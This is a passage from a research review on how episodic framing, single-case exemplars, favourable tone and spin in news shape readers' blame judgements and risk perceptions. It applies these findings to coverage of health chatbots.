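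### Separating the form of a story from its blame

Many of these experiments changed the form of a story and its account of blame at the same time. Researchers often compare an episodic article that blames individuals with a thematic article that blames society. If readers' answers differ, the researchers can't tell whether the form or the blame caused the difference.

Temmann and colleagues found eight studies that equated episodic frames with individual responsibility and thematic frames with societal responsibility. Only one study defined form and blame separately. The reviewers had the same problem when three of them tried to classify the levels of responsibility in the experiments. Their agreement was 0.38 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is the usual minimum. An experiment's results are hard to interpret if trained coders can't agree on what it varied.

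Two short Danish texts show that purely episodic stories can differ in whether they blame the person they describe. Both are news articles about a proposal to cut welfare benefits, written with a journalist's help for *Cognitive Biases and Communication Strength in Social Networks* (Aarøe and Petersen, 2020) and reprinted in its online appendix. The first, which makes the recipient seem to blame, describes Jesper, 31, who has lived on benefits for 11 years and spends most of the day playing war games on the internet. He says he would probably find a job if the benefits were lower. The second, which makes the recipient hard to blame, describes Rikke, 35, a single mother of three with a back injury and anxiety, who wants to work and struggles to afford food at the end of the month.

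The thematic texts varied just as much in the explanations they offered. One combined general evidence with an individual explanation. It reported that 85,000 recipients would gain less than 1,000 kroner a month by working, and suggested that this might be why many preferred to stay at home with their hobbies. The other reported that 80% of the most disadvantaged recipients had severe physical and mental health problems. Comparing Jesper's story with these health figures would show a large "effect of episodic framing", but most of that effect would come from portraying someone as lazy.

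Iyengar's own examples may have already contained someone to blame. *Prime Suspects*, a paper on local crime news, notes that crime episodes often feature a central causal agent, the suspected perpetrator. Viewers who blame the suspect are responding to the story's content as much as its form. The central agent can also be a company, as in an episodic story about a family suing a chatbot's developer over a death. By contrast, a story about a man who ignored a chatbot's clear warning gives viewers only the man to blame.

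Apparent contradictions in the literature make more sense when a story's form is considered separately from whom it blames. *Catch me if you can* (2024), an eye-tracking experiment with 143 people, found that episodic articles with photographs about animal welfare made readers hold both individuals and politicians more responsible than thematic ones did. Support for stricter animal-welfare laws also rose. If personal stories necessarily shifted blame from institutions to individuals, readers should have held politicians less responsible. Springer and Harwood cite a study by Niederdeppe and colleagues (2011) in which the most effective message about the external causes of obesity combined a personal story with general information.

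### Emotion, memory and retelling

Personal stories also affect readers in ways unrelated to deciding who is to blame. Gross (2008), in *Framing Persuasive Appeals*, ran two experiments with a newspaper column against mandatory minimum sentences, which require judges to impose at least a fixed term. Participants read either a thematic version or one of two episodic versions about a woman who had received a harsh sentence. The episodic versions engaged readers' emotions more than the thematic one.

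Here the prisoner's story supports a change in government policy, because sympathy for her is a reason to oppose the law that put her in prison. An emotional response can therefore work in the opposite direction to the one Iyengar predicted. A 2011 study by Lene Aarøe also found stronger emotional reactions to episodic frames. According to *Catch me if you can*, she suggested that these frames are better at turning such reactions into support for whatever position the story argues. That could apply to the Danish welfare stories, where anger at Jesper would increase support for the cut and pity for Rikke would reduce it.

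The evidence on emotion is also mixed. In the animal-welfare experiment, the thematic articles produced stronger emotions, but the episodic ones held readers' gaze longer and produced more policy support. The researchers' statistical model linked longer viewing to greater attribution of political responsibility, which was linked to support for the laws. Attention may therefore explain part of the effect that other researchers have attributed to emotion. Hart (2011), a climate change study cited in the same paper, found more policy support after a thematic frame than after an episodic one.

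Readers may also remember more from personal stories. In *Framed for You* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 395 people, an episodic article about the effects of climate change in Africa led readers to list more thoughts and recall more facts than a thematic version did, although the recall advantage depended partly on how the researchers measured it. This complicates the usual criticism that episodic news entertains without informing, because a personal story can help people take in facts if the article includes them.

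Memory matters more when people hear about a story from someone else. Aarøe and Petersen argue that frames spread best through social networks when they fit people's cognitive biases, and tested this with episodic frames. Each participant read an article containing a personal story and a thematic passage that argued for the same side, then wrote down what they remembered for a new participant to read. Aarøe and Petersen varied the order of the passages, which were about 100 words long in Danish and had been judged equally coherent in a separate test. The personal story survived the retelling better than the thematic passage, whether the article supported or opposed the cut.

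Counting frames in published items may therefore understate how episodic the public conversation about health chatbots is. An article might describe a patient whose chatbot spotted a dangerous combination of medicines, and then give the results of a trial and the views of a regulator. A reader who tells friends about it is likely to mention the patient but leave out much of the rest. If the article named the company's or regulator's responsibilities only in the thematic part, those friends may never hear of them.

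### Exposure to real news

In *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, Boukes (2022) studied the news that people in the Netherlands encountered during the economic crisis of 2009 to 2015. In an experiment, by contrast, participants read what the researcher gives them, usually once. Boukes combined a large content analysis of crisis coverage with a panel survey of 3,270 people to compare their exposure to each kind of frame with changes in whom they blamed.

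People who encountered more episodic news about the crisis came to hold individual citizens *less* responsible for it. Thematic news made no difference to this judgement. Iyengar's theory predicts the opposite effect for episodic news, but the result makes sense if many of the individuals in crisis news had lost their jobs or homes, because readers would see them as victims of the crisis.

The results for political responsibility were closer to Iyengar's prediction. Episodic news reduced blame on politicians and thematic news increased it, but both effects occurred mainly among people with right-wing economic views, a pattern that an average for the whole population would not have shown. Episodic news also reduced blame on citizens, so in this group blame did not simply shift between citizens and politicians. People may instead have blamed banks, foreign governments or nobody in particular.

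Boukes's study is more realistic than the experiments but gives weaker evidence of causation, because people choose their own news. Someone who has begun to feel sorry for the unemployed may seek out stories about them. Following the same people over time reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Other research finds that the effect depends on the audience. *Don't Throw the Frame Out With the Bathwater* (2022) reports mixed results from two experiments, with 815 and 1,019 people, on whether episodic news makes people less inclined to reason in favour of their own group. Episodic stories may have reduced such reasoning among women with weaker gender identities when the news threatened that identity, but not among men or women with stronger gender identities. Opinions about chatbots aren't yet tied to an identity as clearly as opinions about welfare or gender are, so a story might influence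 them more easily, though these studies didn't test that.

### The size of the effects

Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing of all kinds. Across contexts, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, somewhat larger than the small effects usually described. Effects on behaviour were negligible. In the more realistic experiments, where participants saw competing frames, effects were small.

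The meta-analysis covers much more than episodic and thematic frames, so its averages can't show whether Iyengar was right. They do suggest that a single favourable article about a health chatbot could noticeably change the opinions of someone who reads nothing else on the subject. The article would probably have less effect on someone who also sees reports of chatbots giving bad advice, because effects were small when people saw competing frames. If frames barely change political behaviour, such as voting or signing a petition, a researcher would need direct evidence before concluding that they change whether people follow a chatbot's medical advice.

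### From blame to perceived risk

Temmann and colleagues sort the outcomes of the health experiments into attributions of responsibility, policy support, behavioural intentions and emotions, with no category for perceived risk. Participants in the political experiments were likewise asked who had caused a problem and what the government should do about it, but not how great a risk it posed to them.

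Based on this literature, when a story about harm from a chatbot shows only the user, the audience will probably find it harder to see what the developer, the regulator or the health service could have done differently. Some people may become less willing to support rules for these tools. The prediction is weaker for stories that identify a company as the culprit, and it depends on evidence about blame that is inconsistent even for the subjects researchers have studied most.

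Whom people blame doesn't determine how dangerous they will think the chatbot is. Two people might watch the report about the man's double dose and both blame him. One concludes that careful users have nothing to worry about, so her perceived risk falls, while the other's rises because he realises that he often skims chatbots' answers himself. A vivid case may also change how common people think such errors are, a separate effect with its own experiments. Blame and perceived risk can even move in opposite directions. For example, someone may hold a developer fully responsible for a fault but believe that it almost never occurs.

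Favourable stories are even harder to fit into the theory, which Iyengar developed for national problems such as poverty and crime. When a chatbot warns Ruth about her painkiller and her pharmacist changes it, there is no harm to explain. Readers may credit the chatbot, the pharmacist, or Ruth for thinking to ask. We cannot tell from the experiments on blame who will get the credit or how safe readers will then think the chatbot is.

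## Single cases and statistics: how common audiences think a harm is

A story about one patient can change readers' estimates of how common such an outcome is, regardless of whom they blame for it. Exemplification theory, developed mainly by the communication researcher Dolf Zillmann, holds that people estimate how often something happens from the cases they remember, even when they have also read a reliable figure.

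### Why a case may outweigh a figure

In *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior*, Zillmann argues that descriptions or pictures of dangerous incidents force people to pay attention and enter memory with little or no deliberate thought. Incidents that arouse strong emotion stay there longest. When people later face or think about a similar danger, these incidents come to mind unprompted and affect both their estimate of the risk and their fear. A figure such as "8 in 100" takes more effort to recall and doesn't leave a mental image.

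Worrell (2006), in *Exemplification of Health Messages in the Media*, describes exemplification theory as combining two mental shortcuts. With the availability heuristic, people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. With the representativeness heuristic, they treat the examples they remember as a sample of the whole group and give abstract figures little weight. These shortcuts lead to somewhat different predictions. If people rely on ease of recall, one horrifying case could count for more than several dull ones, but if they treat cases as a sample, the proportion that end badly should matter more than how vivid any of them is.

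Either shortcut works well enough when the cases are typical. But journalists often choose a case because it is dramatic or because the person was willing to talk, so the cases readers remember may differ greatly from the group they are taken to represent.

### Carjackings and failing farms

Gibson and Zillmann (1994), in *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports*, gave people a magazine-style report on carjacking, the theft of a car from its driver by force. Zillmann describes the design in detail in *News Effects*. Every version of the report included the rates of four outcomes: fewer than 1% of victims died, about 4% suffered crippling injuries, about 20% had minor injuries and about 75% had trivial ones. Each version also vividly described two carjackings with the same outcome, so that both victims died, for example, or both escaped almost unharmed. There were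 eight versions, two for each outcome, one giving the rates as percentages and the other using phrases such as "extremely rare". Some readers answered questions straight away and others a week later.

People who read about the two deaths grossly overestimated how many victims die, although the article had told them that death was rare. They also considered carjacking a more serious national problem than the other readers did. These effects were no weaker when the article gave exact percentages instead of vague words. According to *News Effects*, readers of the most violent cases underestimated how often victims suffered minimal harm.

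Their estimates were still far below the 100% that two deaths in two carjackings would suggest. The scale on Zillmann's chart of the average estimates ends at 20%. Readers must have combined the cases with the stated rates or with what they already believed. Some of the overestimate may not have come from the stories at all. In a study of almost 500 people's beliefs about causes of death, Hakes and Viscusi confirmed a well-established tendency to overestimate small risks and underestimate large ones. When the correct answer is below 1%, nearly every mistake is an overestimate. The differences between groups of readers are therefore better evidence for the theory than the size of the error in any one group.

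A second experiment, reported in *Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (1996), tested accuracy better. People read about the troubles of a minority of American family farmers. One version described only failing farms, another described failing and successful farms in proportion to their real numbers, and a third blended the two approaches. People estimated how many farms were failing most accurately after reading the proportional version and least accurately after reading the version with only failures. General information that could have corrected the error made little difference.

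The proportional version shows that cases can inform readers as well as mislead them, but it is harder to apply to rare harms. To represent a harm that occurs in 2% of uses proportionally, a journalist would need 50 cases for each bad outcome, and few articles have room for more than three or four. Articles about such harms therefore have to rely mainly on a statistic to convey the risk. Kinnally, Burkett and colleagues (2014), in *Exemplars Can Affect Readers' Judgment About News Story*, found that a pie chart reduced some of the misperception that a photograph had caused, so presenting the statistic as a chart may help.

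Zillmann predicted that the influence of cases would grow with time, because people forget figures sooner than vivid incidents. The evidence for growth is weak. *News Effects* reports that misperceptions of carjacking were markedly greater after a week, but the original paper describes the effect on perceived seriousness as stable. Both may be true, since the first finding concerns frequency and the second seriousness. But in the farm experiment, the effect on frequency estimates was also stable over one or two weeks, and Worrell concludes from both experiments that the effects last but do not strengthen. Even without growth, persistence matters for news, because people usually read it long before they have to make a decision.

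Emotion makes a case more influential. Aust and Zillmann, in *Effects of Victim Exemplification in Television News on Viewer Perception of Social Issues* (1996), showed people news stories about food poisoning and handgun violence with no victims, calm victims or highly emotional ones. Viewers who saw the distressed victims of food poisoning perceived a greater risk to themselves than viewers of the other two versions did. But other experimenters have found that cases influence judgements even when they state only that the event occurred.

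### "How likely?" and "how risky?"

How much a story seems to matter to readers depends on what researchers ask them afterwards. Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015), in *The narrative bias revisited*, showed this with 277 students in Germany, who read about an invented disease and a vaccine against it. They learned that the vaccine caused adverse events in either 5% or 40% of people, and saw a diagram of 100 symbols with the same share coloured in. They then read 20 posts from an online message board, of which either one or eight reported an adverse event. The posts therefore agreed with the statistic for half the students and contradicted it for the rest.

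Each student answered one of three questions first. The table shows how strongly the statistic and the posts influenced answers to that first question. The measure, β, is how many standard deviations the answers changed when the statistic or the share of harmful posts rose by one standard deviation.

| Question asked first | Influence of the statistic (β) | Influence of the posts (β) |
|---|---|---|
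| Probability of adverse events, in per cent | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Probability of adverse events, from "almost zero" to "almost certain" | 0.56 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| How risky the vaccination is, from "not risky at all" to "very risky" | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Students asked for a percentage relied mostly on the statistic, while those asked to rate the risk relied more on the posts. Forgetting can't explain the difference, because about 96% could still repeat the statistic.

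Some of this is reasonable, because perceived risk includes severity, and the posts described what the adverse events were like, which a percentage does not. Students who thought the adverse events were more severe did rate the vaccine as riskier. But the posts still influenced the risk ratings after Betsch and colleagues controlled for perceived severity, and also after they controlled for the students' own probability estimates.

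In a second experiment, 464 people recruited online all learned that the rate was 20%, then read either 10 or 20 posts in which 10%, 20% or 40% of the writers reported harm. The share of harmful posts again influenced the risk ratings (β = 0.38) but had no significant effect on the percentages. The number of posts made no difference, so 8 bad experiences out of 20 had the same effect as 4 out of 10. This supports the idea that people treat stories as a sample, and counts against a rival theory that they simply tally reports of harm.

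The participants may have used the posts only because an experimenter showed them the posts. To test this, Betsch and colleagues let 55 people choose whether to read them. Forty-three did, and the effect was about as strong as among people who had no choice. The effect was also no weaker when the statistic came after the posts.

Researchers studying health chatbots face a trade-off between these two measures. The risk rating is more sensitive to stories, so a study that uses only percentages could miss most of their influence. The rating also predicted better whether people intended to get vaccinated, and in the second experiment the percentage estimates had no relationship with that intention. But researchers can compare only the percentage with a measured error rate, so they can't tell from ratings alone whether the stories misled anyone. If they ask for both, they have to consider the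 order. When the students judged the probability first, whether as a percentage or in words, the influence of the posts on their later risk ratings was 0.16 instead of 0.43.

All the participants in these experiments received a clear statistic about the risk they were judging. Readers of health news often receive none, and chatbots may have no single error rate to report, because errors depend on the model and the question. Without a statistic to weigh against them, stories might influence readers' percentage estimates more than they did in Betsch and colleagues' experiments.

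### Why the meta-analyses disagree

Meta-analyses of stories and statistics seem to contradict one another. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bigsby and Bigman pooled 26 comparisons with 5,480 participants. Messages with exemplars persuaded people more than messages with base rates or without exemplars. The average effect was 0.26, which is small if the figure is a d but medium if it is an r, since that corresponds to a d of about 0.54. Another meta-analysis pooled 65 direct comparisons between narrative and statistical evidence, with 13,113 participants, and found practically no difference in persuasiveness. The average r was 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.014 to 0.045.

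The findings differ partly because the analysts compared different things. Bigsby and Bigman included messages that had neither a case nor a base rate, so some of the effect they found may come from adding a case to a message that had little evidence. The direct comparisons set a case against a statistic, and a case can easily do better than no evidence but no better than a good statistic.

Both meta-analyses also concern persuasion, which limits what we can learn from them about frequency estimates. In a typical persuasion experiment, the story and the statistic support the same conclusion. For example, one leaflet on sunscreen describes a woman with melanoma, another gives the number of melanoma cases, and the researcher asks which is more convincing. In the carjacking experiment, the cases and the statistics pointed in opposite directions within one article. Stories and statistics could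 be equally persuasive on average in the first kind of experiment, and cases could still greatly distort frequency estimates in the second.

An average near zero may also result from opposing effects that cancel out. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis that treated each outcome separately, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while narratives had more influence on intentions. Betsch and colleagues' results were similar, in that the statistic dominated the percentage estimates and the stories dominated the rating that best predicted intentions.

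*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) examined 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, as when a threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally, and statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low. A parent wondering whether to trust a chatbot about a child's fever would be highly engaged, while someone idly reading about progress in AI would not. In environmental communication, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025) found that narratives raised perceived risk and behavioural intentions, especially in videos. If the result for videos extends to health technology, stories on TikTok and YouTube may have more influence than the same stories in print.

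The meta-analysis closest to exemplification theory pooled studies of single cases in media content and found the strongest effects on judgements about the world, such as frequency estimates and perceptions of public opinion. Those effects became less certain when the analysis allowed for related measurements. If an experimenter asks the same people five similar questions, treating the answers as five independent pieces of evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. Later work therefore gives the carjacking and farm experiments some support, but probably less than the number of published effects suggests.

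Researchers have had little success predicting when statistics will influence people more than a single case. Worrell describes a 1997 experiment by Krupat and colleagues in which statistics had more influence on the choice of a car. Zillmann interpreted this to mean that people use numbers that clearly help them decide. Worrell tested this idea with news stories about anxiety linked to smoking, some of which contained more useful information than others. She expected extreme cases to have the least influence on students who cared about the subject and received the more useful version. But the cases did influence these students, as well as students who cared little and received the less useful version. They did not influence the other two groups. This pattern is hard to reconcile with any simple account, including the idea that people with the most at stake rely on the numbers.

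### Stories of harm and stories of success

Under exemplification theory, cases can make a danger look smaller as well as greater, since readers who remember only good outcomes should think that bad ones are rare. Betsch and colleagues found this effect in percentage estimates. When the statistic was 40% and only one post in 20 reported harm, the posts lowered estimates by about as much as they raised them in the opposite situation. On the risk rating, however, posts that reported harm raised perceived risk more than uneventful posts lowered it.

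Few experiments have tested favourable cases properly. Of the six described so far, four included cases that ended well or almost harmlessly: the carjackings with trivial injuries, the successful farms, and the uneventful vaccinations in both of Betsch and colleagues' experiments. The other two, one on smoking and one on food poisoning and handguns, did not. None of the six compared an article about a success with the same article without any case. Without that comparison, researchers can show that a success story leaves people less worried than a disaster story does, but not that it leaves them less worried than they would have been without it.

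A post about an uneventful vaccination also differs from a success story about a health chatbot, because it reports only that nothing went wrong. A story about a chatbot spotting a dangerous combination of medicines tells the reader about a benefit as well as the absence of a harm. Betsch and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Ubel, Jepson and Baron that used stories closer to the chatbot ones, reporting that a medical treatment had succeeded or failed. The stories seemed especially influential when their balance of successes and failures differed from the statistics, but this effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the number of stories.

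Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013), in *Do Third-Person Perceptions Amplify Exemplification Effects?*, directly compared positive and negative cases, although the subject was not a danger. They showed 112 German students a page from a website for rating professors, on which one student praised or criticised a professor and reported that 13 others on the course thought well or badly of him. Cases had more effect on participants who believed that the media influence other people more than themselves, particularly on their judgements of what others thought. Scherr and colleagues note that earlier studies had consistently found that cases influence perceived public opinion more than personal opinion. Someone who reads an enthusiastic account of a chatbot may therefore conclude that most users are satisfied without trusting it themselves.

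### Treating stories as a sample

Mostly favourable coverage can still lead people to overestimate a risk. Suppose a health chatbot makes a harmful error in 2% of uses, but one in ten published stories about it reports such an error and the other nine describe successes. A reader who treats the stories as a random sample of uses will estimate the error rate at 10%, five times the true rate.

This is because harmful uses are more likely to become stories. Two in every 100 uses involve a harmful error, but one in ten stories is about harm and the rest are favourable. The odds of harm are therefore 2 to 98 among uses and 1 to 9 among stories, so a harmful use is about 5.4 times as likely as a harmless one to become a story. A reader of this kind would underestimate the risk only if fewer than one story in 50 reported harm, and coverage described as "generally positive" may report it more often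 than that.

Real readers probably combine the stories with other information, as the carjacking readers did. If someone also knows the true rate of 2% and gives the stories a quarter of the weight, their estimate is ¼ × 10% + ¾ × 2% = 4%, still twice the true rate. Someone who initially suspects that chatbots are wrong 20% of the time and gives the stories half the weight ends at 15%. The coverage has made this person's estimate more accurate, but it is still much too high.

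The calculation changes for people who see only a few stories. If each reader saw five stories at random, about 59% of readers (0.9⁵) would see no reports of harm and, if they relied on nothing else, would conclude that the chatbot never makes a harmful error. The other 41% would see at least one harmful case and estimate the risk at 20% or more. The average estimate would still be 10%, so a researcher who reported only the average would miss that most readers had underestimated the risk. Recommendation systems that show people more of what they have already watched could widen the gap between these two groups.

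Whether readers overestimate or underestimate a risk can also depend on the unit of measurement. The 2% is a rate per use, but the stories are about people. If each use carries an independent 2% chance of a harmful error, someone who consults the chatbot 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). A reader who infers from the stories that one *user* in ten will encounter a harmful error therefore greatly underestimates the risk for regular users, while a reader who infers that one *answer* in ten contains such an error overestimates the rate per use.

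Nobody can yet put real numbers into this example. Zhou and colleagues recorded whether an item about LLMs in health mentioned a risk, but not whether the case it described ended well or badly. An article about a successful diagnosis that also warns of errors would count as mentioning a risk, even though its only case is a success. To find out whether coverage leads readers who treat stories as a sample to overestimate or underestimate how common harm is, researchers would have to code the outcome of each case and compare the share of harmful outcomes with a measured error rate for similar uses.

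### A famous case, and the cases people know

In May 2013 the actor Angelina Jolie wrote in the *New York Times* that she had inherited a harmful variant of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, and had chosen to have both breasts removed as a precaution. In *Do celebrity endorsements matter?*, Desai and Jena (2016) used American insurance records to see how many women were then tested for such variants. The daily rate rose by about 60%, from 0.71 tests per 100,000 women in the 15 working days before the article to 1.13 in the 15 after it. They found no similar rise in the same period of 2012.

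One woman's account evidently changed what many others did, an effect on behaviour that laboratory studies of intentions can't establish. The additional tests may not have gone to the women who needed them most. Among women who took a test, the share who went on to have a mastectomy fell from about 10% to 7%, which suggests that the additional women tested were at lower risk on average. The records don't show what the women believed. Some may have come to think that harmful variants were common, as exemplification theory would predict, while others may only have learned that a test existed. Jolie's article was also both a frightening story about cancer and a success story about medical testing, so it isn't a clear example of either.

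Evidence from outside the laboratory also raises doubts about how much media cases matter. In newer work from the Technical University of Munich, deaths among people the respondents knew were more important for their perception of risk than media coverage was (Becker, 2024). According to Becker, researchers had long considered it settled that dramatic news coverage distorts people's ideas of what kills them. That belief goes back to a single 1978 study, in which Sarah Lichtenstein's team asked people to estimate the annual deaths from about 40 causes and compared the answers with the real figures and with media coverage.

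Personal experience may be a poorer guide to how often chatbots are wrong than to how common a cause of death is. People know when a relative has died of a heart attack, but someone who follows a chatbot's wrong medical advice may recover anyway, or get sicker and blame the illness. Users therefore remember answers that seemed helpful, including some that were wrong, and may hear about such errors only through other people's stories.

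## Favourable tone and missing harms

Stories influence risk estimates partly by giving readers examples of harm, or of harm avoided. Much favourable coverage of technology contains neither. A story might describe how well a chatbot turns a hospital letter into plain English without mentioning danger. It could still make the chatbot seem safer, either because readers infer low risk from high benefit or because the writer left out the harms.

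### Inferring low risk from high benefit

In reality, risk and benefit probably tend to rise together. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that a very useful activity may be dangerous or safe, but a dangerous activity with little benefit is likely to be banned. People's ratings show the opposite pattern. People tend to see smoking and food additives as risky and not very beneficial, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as beneficial and not very risky.

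Finucane and colleagues propose the affect heuristic as an explanation. People judge both risks and benefits from one overall good or bad feeling, so they infer low risk from high benefit. Someone who wants to know how risky X-rays are could list the possible harms and estimate each one, but relying on a general feeling about X-rays is much quicker. If they judge the benefits from the same feeling, anything that improves it will raise perceived benefit and lower perceived risk.

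Ratings of risk and benefit could be negatively correlated without feelings playing any part. Someone rating the risk of antibiotics might calmly subtract the benefits from the harms and report what is left. To test this alternative, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students to rate 23 items, from bicycles to pesticides, and gave about half of the students only 5.2 seconds for each rating. Careful subtraction takes longer than having a feeling, so if feelings produce the correlation, it should become stronger under time pressure.

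Time pressure strengthened the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit, though the evidence is not overwhelming. Across students, the correlation between the risk and benefit ratings of an item averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the figures were −0.71 and 0.07. Correlations calculated within each student's own ratings differed less (−0.45 against −0.33), and the difference was only borderline significant. The two groups had 28 and 26 members, so the result for any single item is unreliable.

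Their second experiment, which is more relevant to news, found that information about a technology's risks changes how people judge its benefits, and vice versa. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated it with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, using the original texts. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each participant read about high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks for all three technologies. The low-benefit text on natural gas, for example, explained that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or running motors.

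The table shows how much people changed their rating of the attribute that they had *not* read about.

| Subject of the texts | Rating of the other attribute | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |

In the first row, which matters most for favourable coverage, people who read only about a technology's benefits lowered their rating of its risk by 0.62 points on a ten-point scale. Some of that drop may have come from rating the same thing twice, which the experiment cannot rule out because it had no group that read nothing in between. Risk ratings in the low-benefit group were expected to rise but fell by 0.14. Subtracting that from 0.62 as a rough correction leaves a drop of about half a point.

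The low-benefit texts convinced readers that the benefits were low but didn't raise perceived risk, and Efendic and colleagues are unsure why. Learning that a technology has limited uses may be too dull to change how people feel about it. People may also know that technologies with little benefit are seldom very dangerous, which would mean that they don't rely on feeling alone. The original results seem to show the same pattern.

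Other figures from these papers make the effect look bigger than it is. The original experiment reported a correlation of −0.74 between changes in the two attributes, and the replication found −0.87 in its American sample and −0.84 in its British one. Each correlation in the replication uses 12 data points, one for each combination of technology and text. These correlations show that the ratings moved in opposite directions fairly consistently, but the individual shifts were modest.

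Neither experiment showed that feelings caused the changes. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good", which would make the two questions nearly the same. That would matter for health chatbots, because a person who lowers a risk rating after reading about a chatbot's benefits may now expect fewer dangerous answers, or may only be expressing approval. Asking people to estimate how many answers in 100 would be dangerous would help distinguish these possibilities, but the experiments didn't include this question.

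### Medical news with and without spin

The texts in those experiments kept risks and benefits apart, which medical news rarely does. Spin is reporting that makes a treatment look more effective or safer than the study's results show, whether or not the writer intends it. It can come from enthusiastic wording or missing facts. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) cites an assessment of stories on Google's health news page, 88% of which contained spin. Common types included leaving out adverse events, claiming that a treatment caused an improvement when the study couldn't show this, and extending results from animals to people. Some stories highlighted one patient's recovery instead of the whole group's results.

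To measure how spin affects readers, Boutron and colleagues chose 30 real news stories about drug studies that had attracted attention in the press or on social media. Ten covered laboratory or animal studies, ten early trials without random assignment, and ten randomised trials. The researchers disguised the drugs and news outlets, then wrote a second version of each story without the spin. They recruited 900 members of Inspire, an American online community for patients and carers, and randomly assigned each to read one version of one story, with 15 readers per version.

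Readers then rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). The last column of the table gives the differences as d, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations.

| Subject of the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) | 0.7 |
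| Early trial without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) | 0.7 |
| Randomised trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) | 0.9 |

These effects are large for framing research and very similar across the three trials. The difference looks greatest for randomised trials, but the confidence intervals overlap too much to be sure.

Even readers of the stories rewritten without spin seem to have been too optimistic, which suggests that spin worsened an existing overestimate. The standard caution for a laboratory or animal study included the fact that less than 1% of drugs tested this way are approved for use in patients, yet these readers rated the likelihood of benefit at 5.8 out of 10. The scale isn't a percentage, and an unapproved drug might still help someone, but 5.8 is hard to reconcile with an approval rate below 1%.

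Perceived benefit is only indirectly related to risk, but Boutron and colleagues also asked a much more closely related question, how safe readers thought the treatment would be, from 0 (very unsafe) to 10 (very safe). The paper's main text gives no safety figures and reports only that the secondary outcomes, including safety, were consistent with the main result. *Spin happens* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2019) reports that readers of the stories with spin gave higher average safety ratings. The full results are in a supplementary file and a chart. According to a published correction, the labels for the secondary outcomes had shifted in the original chart, so anyone using it may read the safety result from the wrong line.

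The affect heuristic predicts higher safety ratings, since a reader impressed by a drug's benefits should also think it safer. Missing information could also explain them. Stories with spin often omit adverse events, and the researchers added cautions to all 30 rewritten stories. The caution for laboratory and animal studies warned that it could take years to learn whether the treatment was safe for humans. A reader who gives a lower safety rating after that warning may simply have understood it, without feeling any differently about the treatment.

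The rewrites changed much more than the tone. The researchers changed every headline, removed exaggerated wording from 29 stories, and altered or deleted interviews with investigators or experts in 18. In 26 stories, they found results stretched beyond what the study supported. To separate the effect of tone from that of information, they would have needed two more versions of each story, one enthusiastic with the caution and one sober without it. If the enthusiastic version with the caution had scored as low as the full rewrite, the caution would explain the difference. If the sober version without the caution had scored just as low, tone and the other deletions would be enough to explain it. The trials compared only the original stories with the full rewrites, so the difference of 1.7 to 2.3 points can be attributed only to all the changes together.

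The participants also differed from the general public. Boutron and colleagues emailed 80,763 people to recruit their 900 readers, most of whom were women over 50. Random assignment makes the comparison between versions fair, but younger people or less frequent news readers might not respond as strongly. More than half of the participants said they relied on health news for decisions about their own health, which makes them a useful group to study. But none had a personal reason to want the treatment they read about, and the trials didn't test whether anyone acted differently afterwards.

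### Changing the wording around the same facts

Otieno, Spada and Renkl (2013) came closer to isolating tone in *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning*. They gave 91 German students a newspaper article about the Asian ladybird, an invasive insect that can spoil the taste of wine. Everyone read the same 610 words about the insect. Only the headline and the opening and closing paragraphs differed, and those paragraphs dealt with invasive species in general. One version used dramatic vocabulary, another described invasive species as alien intruders, a third added personal quotations and vivid descriptions of other species, and a fourth was neutral.

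All three emotive versions made readers see the ladybird as riskier than the neutral version did, and produced stronger negative emotions. The facts about the ladybird were the same in each version, so missing information about it can't explain the difference. But the version with quotations also described damage by other species, so its readers learned facts that the neutral group didn't. The dramatic version is a better test of wording because its content was close to the neutral version's. Its result suggests that wording alone can change perceived risk, at least for a subject readers know little about.

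Otieno and colleagues tested more alarming wording but not more favourable wording, so the experiment can't show how much a favourable tone would lower perceived risk. A favourable version might have had a smaller effect, or none, because a neutral article about a ladybird causes little worry to begin with. Readers of the emotive versions learned more overall but came away with a more lopsided picture of the subject. An enthusiastic article about a health chatbot might likewise teach people a lot about what it can do but little about where it fails.

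### Where spin begins

Journalists often repeat spin that was already in their sources. Researchers followed 70 randomised trials from the scientific paper to the press release and the news. Spin appeared in the conclusions of 28 of the 70 abstracts and in 33 of the press releases. The researchers found news coverage of 41 trials, and 21 of those news items contained spin. The press releases appeared between December 2009 and March 2010 on EurekAlert, the service from which Zhou and colleagues later took their press releases about LLMs.

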